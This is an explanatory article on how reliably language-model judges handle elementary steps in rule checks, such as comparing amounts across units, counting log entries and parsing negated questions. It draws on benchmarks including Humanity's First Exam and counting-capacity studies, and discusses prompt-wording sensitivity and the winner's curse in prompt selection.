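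Sasaki and colleagues investigated how the models decide by trying to predict their preferences with simple formulas. If a model converted both quantities to one unit and compared them, the margin between them should predict its preference well. For Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, the margin explained 69% of the variation in preference across all questions, but only 2% when it was between −0.2 and 0.2. In that range, two cruder clues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

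Suppose a parcel may be at most 1.2 m long. A parcel of 110 cm complies and one of 130 cm doesn't, but both have a larger numeral and a smaller unit than the limit. A judge that relied on those two clues alone would give both parcels the same verdict and get one of them wrong. The narrow range is still wide enough to include every parcel between 76 cm and 1.9 m under this rule, because a margin of 0.2 means that one quantity is about 1.6 times the other.

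The study doesn't show that larger commercial models use the same shortcut, but it suggests an easy precaution of converting every value to the unit in the rule before passing it to the judge.

Dates and times also need a common scale. A claim dated 10/07/2026 came before a deadline of 1 September only if the date means 10 July rather than 7 October, and a 5 p.m. deadline depends on the time zone. Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses, and Yuchi and colleagues only bare numbers, so their results don't show how often a company's judge would get a deadline wrong. Writing dates as 2026-07-10 at least removes the ambiguity and puts the most important digits first, as in an ordinary number.

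### When the model has to find the numbers

In practice, the two values rarely appear side by side in a short question. The NumericBench benchmark in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests comparison within long lists and tables. In one question, the model must find the position of the smallest number between positions 20 and 80 of a list. In another, it must take the 45 days with the most trading in a stock and find the one with the lowest closing price. Each question has eight answer options, so random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

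GPT-4o got 30.6% of these comparison questions right for number lists, 33.0% for stock tables and 64.2% for weather tables. DeepSeek-V3 scored 27.0%, 22.5% and 35.8%, in the same order. Three undergraduates answered everything correctly.

These questions test much more than comparison, though the results are often cited as evidence that models can't compare numbers. Finding the smallest of 61 numbers takes 60 comparisons, and the model also has to report that number's position. GPT-4o was right only 41.7% of the time on questions that just required finding something in a list, such as the first position of −3095. It could therefore have failed many of the comparison questions without ordering any two numbers wrongly.

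One of the benchmark's retrieval questions is closer to a compliance check. It asks on which date the dew point first dropped below 9.15°C, much as a company might ask when an employee's spending first went over a limit. GPT-4o scored 15.4%, barely above guessing, on the weather retrieval questions, which include this one. The tables averaged about 27,000 tokens, and their length probably caused many of the errors. Accuracy was generally lower on longer tables and lists, and for most models it also fell when the researchers added irrelevant columns to the stock and weather tables.

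Newer models can do far better. Ni reports 98.3% for GPT-5.4 on one group of NumericBench's list questions, but 33.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 66% and 69% for Gemini 3. The survey doesn't explain the 64-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could partly be due to differences in how they formatted their answers.

A model may also have both numbers and fail to use them. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests two ways of finding out which of two entities ranks higher on a numerical attribute. Either the model answers directly, or it gives a number for each entity and the researchers compare the numbers. The second way was consistently and substantially more accurate, so the models often chose wrongly even though their own numbers implied the right answer. The models recalled these numbers from memory, whereas a judge usually has them in its prompt, but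 splitting the task should work there too. The judge can copy out the amount, the limit and their units, and a line of code can compare them. The judge could still make a copying mistake, but a person could spot that more easily than a wrong verdict.

### At the limit

"Which is larger?" has no correct answer when the two values are equal, so the tests of paired numbers and quantities don't measure whether a model distinguishes "at most 75" from "under 75". Exact ties are rare among random numbers but probably common among expense claims, since employees know the limit. Suppose 4% of claims are for exactly 75 euros and a judge reads "at most" as "under". It would wrongly refuse all of those claims but could still score 100% on a test that included none for exactly 75 euros.

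An average error rate can also mislead because it depends on how many values fall just above or below the limit. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of claims between 70 and 80 euros, roughly GPT-4.1's error rate on close pairs in mixed notation, and on 0.1% of all others. If a test uses random amounts and 2% of them fall in that range, the judge's measured error rate is 0.5%. At a company where 30% of claims fall in that range, the same judge is wrong on 6.1% of all claims, about twelve times the rate measured in the test.

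*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives models engineering problems, some of which have a flaw that puts the design slightly over a limit, in some cases by less than 2%. A model rejects a flawed problem by withholding a required answer, and answering as usual counts as accepting the flaw. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, accepted six flawed problems in one setting of the test, so even a recent model can accept a small violation.

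The study also cautions that a model may print a number close to the limit without having determined which side of the limit it is on. Rounding in the printed answers explained much of the Claude models' typical error on beam problems. In an expense check with a 75-euro limit, a dollar receipt that converts to 75.30 euros would pass if the judge rounded it to 75.

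## Does the wording of a rule or question change the answer?

Every error rate so far was measured for a particular model with a particular prompt. In the membership test, the same seven models made no errors with a few templates and some errors with nearly all the rest. If rewording the expense rule changes the verdicts on the same claims, a company can lower its error rate without changing the model, but it can't assume that a published rate applies to its own prompt.

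### Ten ways to ask for eight words

The October 2026 audit *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* varies only how an instruction states a number. The researchers wrote 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every request three times per wording, and a program counted the words in each answer. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved answers averaged about three words regardless of the required length, possibly because of a fault in the researchers' software. The table shows how often the other eleven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote exactly the right number of words.

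| Instruction, for a target of eight | Correct length | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% | |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than eight words | 36.9% | −12.2 |
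| Avoid exceeding or falling short of eight words | 34.0% | −15.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from eight | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except eight | 18.7% | −30.5 |

Four of these wordings come from a second run, in which the plain instruction scored 49.2%, so the baseline was stable.

Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, since "do not fail to" didn't lower scores. The researchers also tested two longer positive sentences on nine of the models. "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words" scored 6.7 points below the plain instruction. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" scored 18.2 points below, nearly as large a drop as with the first "avoid" wording on the same models. In all these tests, the wordings that keep the phrase "exactly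 eight words" lost at most 7 points, and all the others lost more than 8. The audit wasn't designed to test this pattern, so it may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check.

The effect of a wording varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.7% to 4.7% but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.8 (82.3% to 79.0%). "Use no word count except eight" cut Opus's score from 80.7% to 24.0% and moved it from first place to fifth. Under that wording, 24.1% of the pairs of models that didn't tie swapped places, so a benchmark with a single template can also rank models wrongly.

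### Looser limits, single keywords and human readers

Wording mattered less when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. Six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 85.8% with a prohibition and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording. When they had to use a given keyword exactly once, the rates were 77.4%, 55.3% and 44.3%. In most failures, the model left the keyword out, as if it had read the instruction as a ban on the word. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly.

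A fourth task required an answer in JSON, a strict data format, with no surrounding text. The "avoid" wording had the highest average score, 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive instruction. But almost all of the gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%, and four of the six models scored below 7% with every wording. This result is therefore weak evidence that "avoid" helps with formatting in general.

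The wordings might differ in meaning to a human reader, which could explain the differences in compliance. To check this, five annotators judged whether each of six wordings required exactly the stated number of words, at all four target lengths. They agreed unanimously on the plain instruction and on "Your answer should have no length other than eight words". Agreement on the other four wordings was 90% to 95%. The "no length other than" wording lowered compliance by 12.2 points, so ambiguity explains little of that drop, although five people are a small sample. The annotators only read the instructions, so nobody knows whether people would also miss the required length more often under the awkward wordings.

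### What carries over to a judge

The audit tests whether models obey a rule, so the 49.5% doesn't estimate how often a judge would miscount the words in a finished text. Some of the failures also have no equivalent in judging. For example, when the rule was "Use no word count except eight", 9.3% of answers were at most two words long, such as "Jupiter".

The requests and the checking program stayed the same, so the drops must come from how the models processed the instruction. A judge also has to process the rule, so it's reasonable to expect that some judges would apply "avoid filing more than three claims" differently from "at most three claims". The size and direction of the difference can't be predicted from the audit, but a company can measure them by testing both wordings on the same claims.

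### Questions with "not" in them

A judge's accuracy depends on the wording of the question as well as the wording of the rule. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about simple inferences, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For example, if someone must be at a party, will he probably be there? Average accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.4% across five positive phrasings. Asking "is it false that" instead of "is it true that" cut accuracy from 71.0% to 58.4%, and accuracy was only 29.2% with "does it not follow that".

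The researchers then compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the single-word forms and 33.6% with the forms that use "not". Hasan and colleagues point out that questions with "not" can be ambiguous. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" usually invites agreement, so a "yes" means that he will be there. This ambiguity seems to explain nearly all of the drop for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the single-word forms and 17.5% with "not", and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% and 20.8%. Under the other reading of the question, the scores with "not" become 82.5% and 79.2%, so these models seem to have used that reading and answered about equally well. A company should therefore avoid asking its judge "Does this claim not comply?", because a "yes" could mean either that the claim complies or that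 it doesn't.

The ambiguity doesn't affect "is it false that", so that 12.6-point loss is a real weakness. Many of the models also tended to give one answer whatever the question. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was correct. A judge that tends to answer "yes" will approve too many claims if the question is "Does this claim comply?" and refuse too many if it is "Does this claim break the rule?" Asking both questions about a sample of claims would reveal this bias.

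Open questions with a negation cause a different error. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not" or a similar word into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models also do this. Some repeats may be sensible guesses that the user made a typo, since hardly anyone asks such questions. But models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues found that a model handles "not" partly by suppressing the original answer, and the model can still give that answer if it is strongly supported.

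*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise finds that models respond internally to a negation even when their answers don't show it. A Llama 3.1 model preferred the right answer on 50.5% of negated prompts, and disabling components the researchers regard as shortcuts raised this to up to 67.8%.

### Colons, capitals and worked examples

The best-known study of prompt format, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only details such as colons, spacing and capital letters in labels like "Passage:" and "Answer:". The median difference in accuracy between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, but on one task LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points, the figure later papers usually quote.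 Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They gave seven models 12 templates each. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when software compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also reports a remaining range of 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation, so it probably means 1.7.) *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) finds, in 140,000 answers from four models, that differences in accuracy depend strongly on whether software can read the answer. Unreadable answers are still a problem for a company whose software has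 to read the verdicts.

Average accuracy can also stay the same across templates while answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, while on the rest its answers were all correct or all wrong. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the differences. Even on the science questions, the share with mixed results was 14%. Many of the other questions were far harder than comparing two amounts, so these shares probably overstate the problem for elementary steps. Still, the choice of template could determine whether an employee's claim is refused.

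Worked examples in the prompt can also affect accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. It also cites a 2022 study in which reordering the examples caused large swings, and the best order for one model often wasn't the best for another. In the number comparisons, the single solved example likewise had a large effect on Llama 2's results but almost none on GPT-4.1's.

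There is less evidence on whether the order of the answer options matters in simple tasks. Order affected some older models' answers in the number comparisons and some judges' choices between two responses. It seems to be an open question whether current models give different verdicts when asked "complies or does not comply" rather than "does not comply or complies".

### One word or written steps

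Letting the model write before it answers is often the most effective change to a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to 2022, when Wei and colleagues put worked examples with written steps into the prompt, a method they called chain of thought. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding only "Let's think step by step" also helped on many benchmarks, though often less than examples written for the task.

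When models count, asking for written steps has a far larger effect than any rewording in the audit's main table. It raised accuracy by 56 percentage points when models had to keep track of several people's points, and OLMo gained even more on long lists by writing out the items first. A model that must answer in one word has to finish the count before it writes anything, but a model that writes out steps can use the partial results already in its text.

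Written steps don't help on every task. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues on tasks from cognitive psychology, where the reasoning model o1-preview scored up to 36.3% lower than GPT-4o did without written steps. This is a reason to test both with and without written steps, although these tasks resemble an expense check less than counting does.

### Can the right prompt remove the errors?

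There is good evidence that a better prompt can raise average accuracy, which is a weaker claim than that some prompt removes the errors for every model and every item. The gain depends on the starting prompt. In the audit, a company that began with "Use no word count except eight" could gain 31 points, but one that began with the plain instruction could gain almost nothing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used software to search for better prompts for university-level mathematics questions. Most of the eleven models improved, in one case from 24.9% to 30.2%, but three did slightly worse than with the default prompt.

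The claim about every model and item has much less support. It held in the membership test, but only on 22 very short lists, and it fails for every wording in the length audit. The highest score there was 83%, from Claude Opus 4.8 with the wording "Avoid using any number of words other than" the target, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 5% with the same wording. The plain instruction had nearly the best average, yet it was the outright best of the original six wordings for only three of the eleven models. Even with written steps, six of 18 models made errors on the points totals. These results don't prove that no perfect prompt exists, since nobody can try them all. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of plain text and three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also found no format that was best overall.

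### Why the winning prompt looks too good

Trying many prompts and keeping the best is sensible, but the best prompt's score on the test questions will, on average, overstate its accuracy. Suppose a company writes 100 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 95%, and tests each on 200 claims. Each prompt is expected to make 10 errors, but if the errors are independent, the best prompt will by chance make only about 3.2 on average, for an apparent accuracy of 98.4%. Its expected accuracy on new claims is still 95%. The overestimate is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same claims, because chance then raises or lowers their scores together.

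Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises because researchers use the same data to pick the prompt and to grade it, and that it can happen even if the model learns nothing from the test questions.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Luck explains only part of that gap, because their reference gives almost equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, and the winner may really be better than the others. When they repeatedly chose a winner on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, the average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both. That difference is a better estimate of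 the winner's curse in their data. For a step with a true error rate of 1%, an overstatement of 0.8 points would hide most of the errors.

The remedy is to choose the wording on one set of examples and measure its error rate on another. A company with 400 labelled claims could use 200 for each. If it dislikes the result and tries more wordings, it needs new claims for the next measurement.

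## Have newer models and longer reasoning removed the errors?

Most of the error rates so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and many of the tests required the model to answer immediately. Newer models may no longer make these errors, or they may have reached an accuracy ceiling, a level below 100% that scores approach but do not pass as models or prompts change. To find out which, researchers have to give the same test to many models, preferably with different release dates and with reasoning both on and off.

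Two large studies from 2026 come close to testing this. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests 18 recent models on a broad mix of easy questions. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tests 205 models on a single task, counting identical items.

### Sixteen correct answers

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one prompt, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The models couldn't search the web or run code.

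The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k from repeated runs to variants of a question. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers. The researchers put every prompt to every model six times, so they had to estimate this. If a model answers prompt i correctly c_i times out of six, the estimate that follows from the usual formula for pass^k is

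family score = the product of C(c_i, 4) / C(6, 4) over the four prompts

and family pass^4 is the average over all families. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 1 to 1/3. The published results fit this formula, since the best one, 92.4%, is equivalent to 125.7 families out of 136, and simply counting the families passed would give a whole number.

Kelly and colleagues report that the top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, though it also solved nearly every family at least once. The models were mostly able to answer these questions but didn't do so consistently.

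### 7.6% of what?

Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. Its score of 92.4% is the chance of getting all 16 answers to a family of questions right, so the remaining 7.6% is the chance of at least one mistake in those 16 answers. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, treats the 7.6% as the error rate per question and concludes that the best model gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

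If those errors had been independent, Astra would have passed only 0.978^16 = 70% of the families. It did much better because its errors cluster, and the formula for the family score shows roughly how much they cluster. Across 136 families, Astra lost 0.076 · 136 = 10.3 points. A family with any mistake loses between 2/3 of a point and a whole point, so all of Astra's mistakes were in 11 to 15 families. About 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong, which means it was wrong 20% to 27% of the time in those families and never in the other 120 or so.

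People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models. At that rate, sixteen independent answers would all be right only 21% of the time. The real figure for people would probably be higher, because their errors cluster too. Even so, a model can fail many families and still make fewer mistakes than a person.

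### Questions chosen because a model failed them

The exam's error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, the researchers gave each candidate seed prompt four times to each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, the prompt was simple and relatable, and a failure on it looked absurd.

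Such a filter can greatly raise the measured error rate. Suppose every model has an error rate of 0.1% on each of 950 simple questions and 20% on each of another 50, for an average of 1.1%. In 20 attempts, a question from the first group has a 2% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, and one from the second group has a 99% chance. The filter would keep about 19 of the easier questions and 49 of the harder ones, and the average error rate on those 68 would be 14.5%.

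This makes sense for finding weaknesses, because questions that every model gets right don't reveal differences between models. But a company can't use the 2.2% as an estimate of how often Astra would misread a claim.

The filter also complicates comparisons over time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) claims that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months. Some of that progress would have appeared even if newer models were no better, because a question could get into the exam when an older model got it wrong by chance, while later models played no part in the selection. The progress may still be mostly real, but the announcement gives no figures for it.

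### Mostly pictures

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image caused 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting distinct objects caused 23%. Of the exam's 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only.

Text prompts make up 42% of the exam but account for at most 27% of wrong answers. If Astra's errors were divided the same way, its error rate on text was at most 2.2% · 0.27 / 0.42, or about 1.4%, compared with at least 2.8% on prompts with images. This estimate is rough, because the best model's errors may be divided differently from other models' errors.

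For an expense judge, the visual errors matter if employees submit photographs of receipts. If the claims arrive as text, the most relevant part of the exam is small: 13 families on following strict formatting rules and prohibitions, eight on manipulating symbols by rule, and three on basic arithmetic. The first group tests whether a model follows rules itself, rather than whether it can judge if a claim follows them. With so few families, even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt. A model that passed all 13 families on strict instructions could still fail up to 21% of such families, at the 95% confidence level. For the three arithmetic families, the limit is 63%.

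The exam is therefore good evidence that the newest models still get some easy questions wrong, including some in plain text, but it doesn't reliably show how often they fail at any particular elementary step.

### Counting the same letter over and over

Dai and Fan's test is much narrower, which lets them measure one step precisely. Each prompt repeats a single character, such as "a, a, a, a", and the model has to say how many there are. The researchers start with a short sequence and try every length once.

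Their measure is the counting capacity, the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. Let x_n be 1 if the answer at length n is exactly right and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model is right with probability p₁ up to some length τ and with probability p₂ beyond it, where p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below. The likelihood of the whole record is then

L = ∏(n ≤ τ) p₁^x_n · (1 − p₁)^(1 − x_n) × ∏(n > τ) p₂^x_n · (1 − p₂)^(1 − x_n)

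and the capacity is the value of τ that makes L largest. Dai and Fan report a capacity only if two probabilities fit the record better than one, after a penalty for the extra complexity.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a capacity of 89 and Claude Fable 5 had one of 317. The median over all measurements was 50 and the highest was 627. Dai and Fan were prepared to measure capacities of up to 3,000, but every model with a clear result lost count long before that. Accuracy usually stayed close to 100% and then fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range that was typically a tenth of the capacity, or about five items for a model with a capacity of 50.

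A model with a capacity of 50 can still miscount shorter sequences, because the capacity doesn't mark the first mistake. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, after which the model went back to counting correctly. Each length came up once, so a model with a capacity of 50 answered 50 questions within its range, and one slip among them is an error rate of 2%. Slips could be rarer on very short sequences, so this isn't an estimate for lists of three or four claims.

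When the count exceeded their capacity, many models gave round numbers, as models did on the long lists of cities and chemicals. Others were off by a fixed amount, often exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors, and the last digit of its answers stayed correct. A model that makes this mistake would count 250 entries as 150 and approve a log that breaks a limit of 200. Asking for the answer in English words didn't help, so the error doesn't seem to arise when the model writes the number down.

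Dai and Fan also trained linear probes on six open models. In the tests with 3 to 15 words, a probe could usually read the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong. In the longer sequences, the count was readable while the model was within its capacity, but past that point no probe at any depth recovered it exactly. The early layers still contained a rough signal of the size, but in the last layer that signal fell as the true count rose. The exact count therefore seems to get lost on long lists, whereas on short ones the model may have it and fail to report it.

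### Slow progress since the first models

When Dai and Fan grouped the models by release year, the median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold from the lowest to the highest group. The median context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew about 80-fold. The median model now loses count after using 0.045% of its window. A company therefore can't assume that a judge can count the entries in a log just because the log fits into the prompt.

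The 1.6-fold rise is probably a poor guide to the strongest models, though. Each year's median includes large and small models, and capacity is strongly related to size (the correlation with total parameters is 0.69). If companies release many small models in a year, the median can be low even if the largest models improve. Single measurements also vary, sometimes by 20% to 30% for the same model, but this matters less for a median over many models.

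Changing the repeated character or the separator can affect how high a model can count far more than switching to a newer release does. One leading model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The choice of separator would not affect the result of a program that counted items.

Dai and Fan ran 16 models on 11 combinations of character and separator to see how much capacity depends on the model. Differences between models explained 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between combinations explained 6%. The rest came from chance and from combinations that suited some models better than others. The combinations' share was small because the 16 models differed so widely in capacity, so it is consistent with the fall from 89 to 19. Among six open models with similar capacities, the model explained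 39% of the variance and the combination 30%. A company that has narrowed its choice to a few similar models should therefore test them on its own log format.

### Why writing things down doesn't help

Dai and Fan compared 77 pairs, each the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, so the parameters did not differ within a pair. The median change in capacity from switching reasoning on was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair.

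Sixteen of the reasoning models ran out of tokens before finishing. With four times the token budget, they gained a median of 12 items, and the median difference over all pairs rose from zero to one item. Individual models changed much more. Of six open models, two gained 64% and 113%, while another lost 40% because it kept recounting the items in groups until it ran out of tokens. Reasoning can therefore affect a given model even when the median difference is zero.

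Written steps removed most of the errors in other counting tests, so it is surprising that reasoning doesn't help more here. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical. Suppose a model is halfway through a row of 120 a's and writes "60 so far". To continue, it has to find the 61st "a", but all the letters look the same and the note doesn't show where the model stopped. In an expense log, a note such as "third claim: taxi on 14 May" identifies a particular entry, so the model can find its place again.

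Their other tasks support this explanation. In one, the model follows four objects through a series of swaps. It can tell the swaps apart and write down where each object is after every one. Reasoning raised the number of swaps that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Three models also followed long chains of references and streams of updates at lengths up to several times their counting capacity.

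Numbering each letter while copying the sequence can only work as far as the model copies accurately. When Dai and Fan asked two models to reproduce the sequence exactly, both made mistakes after a few hundred items. That was still more than the models could count, so a numbered copy should extend the count at least a little. But Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised the counting capacity above what the plain question achieved, and they don't fully explain why.

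On Humanity's First Exam, too, Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning helps much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception. If a model has misread a letter on a neon sign, further reasoning is unlikely to correct the error.

The lists in WhatCounts fit Dai and Fan's explanation less well. They contain no duplicates, yet more reasoning hardly changed o3's accuracy. Distinct items make it possible to keep useful notes, but some of these lists have hundreds of items, so the model may not have written them all out, or may have made mistakes while copying.

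Real logs fall in between. Most entries differ in date or amount, but an employee who takes the same bus every day may produce a run of identical lines. Adding a row number to each line takes almost no effort and would make them distinct, but nobody seems to have tested this on compliance logs.

### Counting only the entries that matter

One of Dai and Fan's experiments was closer to the expense rule than any of the fixed-list tests. They mixed a target item with other items and asked for the number of targets, much as a judge must count one employee's claims in a log full of other people's. The six open models had to answer immediately, and their accuracy was between 10% and 48% at counts they handled easily when all the items were the same.

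These models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, aren't the strongest available, and couldn't write out their steps. Notes made a large difference in the object-tracking task and should help here too, because the model can list the matching entries before it counts them. Still, the result suggests that picking out the right entries causes more errors than counting them.

A judge may also have other work to do in the same prompt. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of references as well as count, its capacity fell to 67% of the usual value. Dai and Fan tested added tasks on only two models, and most of the other tasks had little effect. A capacity of about 60 would still be plenty for a weekly limit of three claims.

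Dai and Fan are interested in counting for a different reason, which doesn't matter for an expense judge. They think it may be the simplest case of keeping track of something that every step changes, an ability that long projects require. Across 24 models, counting capacity was related to the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research organization METR, even after they allowed for general capability. They found this relation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it survived a correction for that screening. They stress that they haven't shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

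### Tests that models have since passed

There is good reason not to expect any of these errors to last, because newer models have often passed tests that researchers built around a weakness of language models. One such test, SimpleBench, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, social intelligence and tricks of wording. It is designed so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%.

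Its website used to state that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable, the best at the time with 81.9%. The makers have since crossed out that claim and the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle, which compared human reasoning with that of leading models, so at least one model has presumably passed the human score.

These results don't show that models have stopped making simple mistakes, since a model that scores 84% still gets about one question in six wrong. The scores are also averages over five runs, so they don't show how often a model gets the same question right every time. The human score comes from only nine people, so it could easily be a few points too high or too low.

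Models have made even more striking progress on hard problems. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. Each would take a leading researcher about a day. Astra initially scored close to 90%, but some of its apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the human answers. Astra could use the web and other tools, whereas the models that took Humanity's First Exam could not.

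Such aids can have a large effect. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with software its maker designed and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. A claim that a model has "solved" a test should therefore describe the set-up. The right set-up for counting already exists, since a few lines of code can count any number of a's.

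The history of these tests is a reason to expect scores on simple steps to keep rising, especially once a benchmark draws attention to them. But passing a test usually means reaching a high average or outscoring people, and a company that checks 100,000 claims needs to know whether the remaining error rate is 1% or 0.01%. None of these tests is large enough to distinguish those two rates.

### Is there a ceiling?

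The answer depends on the step. Models in one 2026 study made no mistakes when comparing two short numbers in the same notation, so there is no sign of a ceiling on accuracy for that step. When the notations differed, even the best model made errors, and nobody appears to have repeated that test on the newest models or with reasoning switched on. Those errors seem unlikely to be permanent, because training alone removed most of them in small open models. Values close to a limit are a bigger concern. Claude Opus 5 still accepted some designs that were slightly over the limit, but there are no results across older and newer models to show a trend.

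It is unclear whether newer models and longer reasoning have removed errors in set membership. Older models already scored above 99% on four-item lists, so newer ones have little room to improve there. The high false positive rate on long lists of pairs is more worrying, and it comes from a 2025 model that answered without reasoning.

The evidence is clearest for counting, where the answer depends on the kind of list. On short lists of distinct items, some newer models can count further than models from 2024 could. On long runs of identical items, every model with a clear result still has a limit, and reasoning doesn't usually raise it, though the best model's limit is more than ten times the median model's.

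When a compliance judge has to count something, it is most often selected entries in a mixed log. The low scores on this task come from open models that had to answer immediately, and there seem to be no comparable results for the strongest models with reasoning switched on.

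## What happens when one rule needs several simple steps?

The expense rule takes three steps: a comparison, a membership test and a count. Suppose a judge gets each of them right 99% of the time and the errors are independent. It then gets all three right with probability 0.99³, or 97.0%. The count itself contains many smaller steps, however. If the log holds 75 entries, the judge has to test each one for the employee's name and for the week, which makes 150 tests. At 99.5% accuracy per test, the chance of getting through the log without a mistake is

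0.995^150 ≈ 47%

The arithmetic correctly gives the probability that every step is right, but the probability that the verdict is right can be much higher.

The 47% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If each of n steps has an error rate e, the probability of getting them all right can be anywhere from 1 − n·e (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − e. It is lowest when no two errors fall on the same claim and highest when errors always fall together, for instance because the judge gets every step wrong on a few badly scanned claims and makes no errors on the rest. For three steps at 99% accuracy, the range is 97% to 99%, so the assumption hardly matters, but for 150 steps at 99.5%, the range is 25% to 99.5%. Measured errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is probably above 47%, but finding out by how much would require testing the judge on whole logs.

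### When a wrong step doesn't change the verdict

As with the 90 euro claim, one broken condition is enough for a refusal and can hide errors on the other two. The table shows the effect on a judge that is 99% accurate on each of three independent steps.

| The claim | All three steps right | Verdict right |
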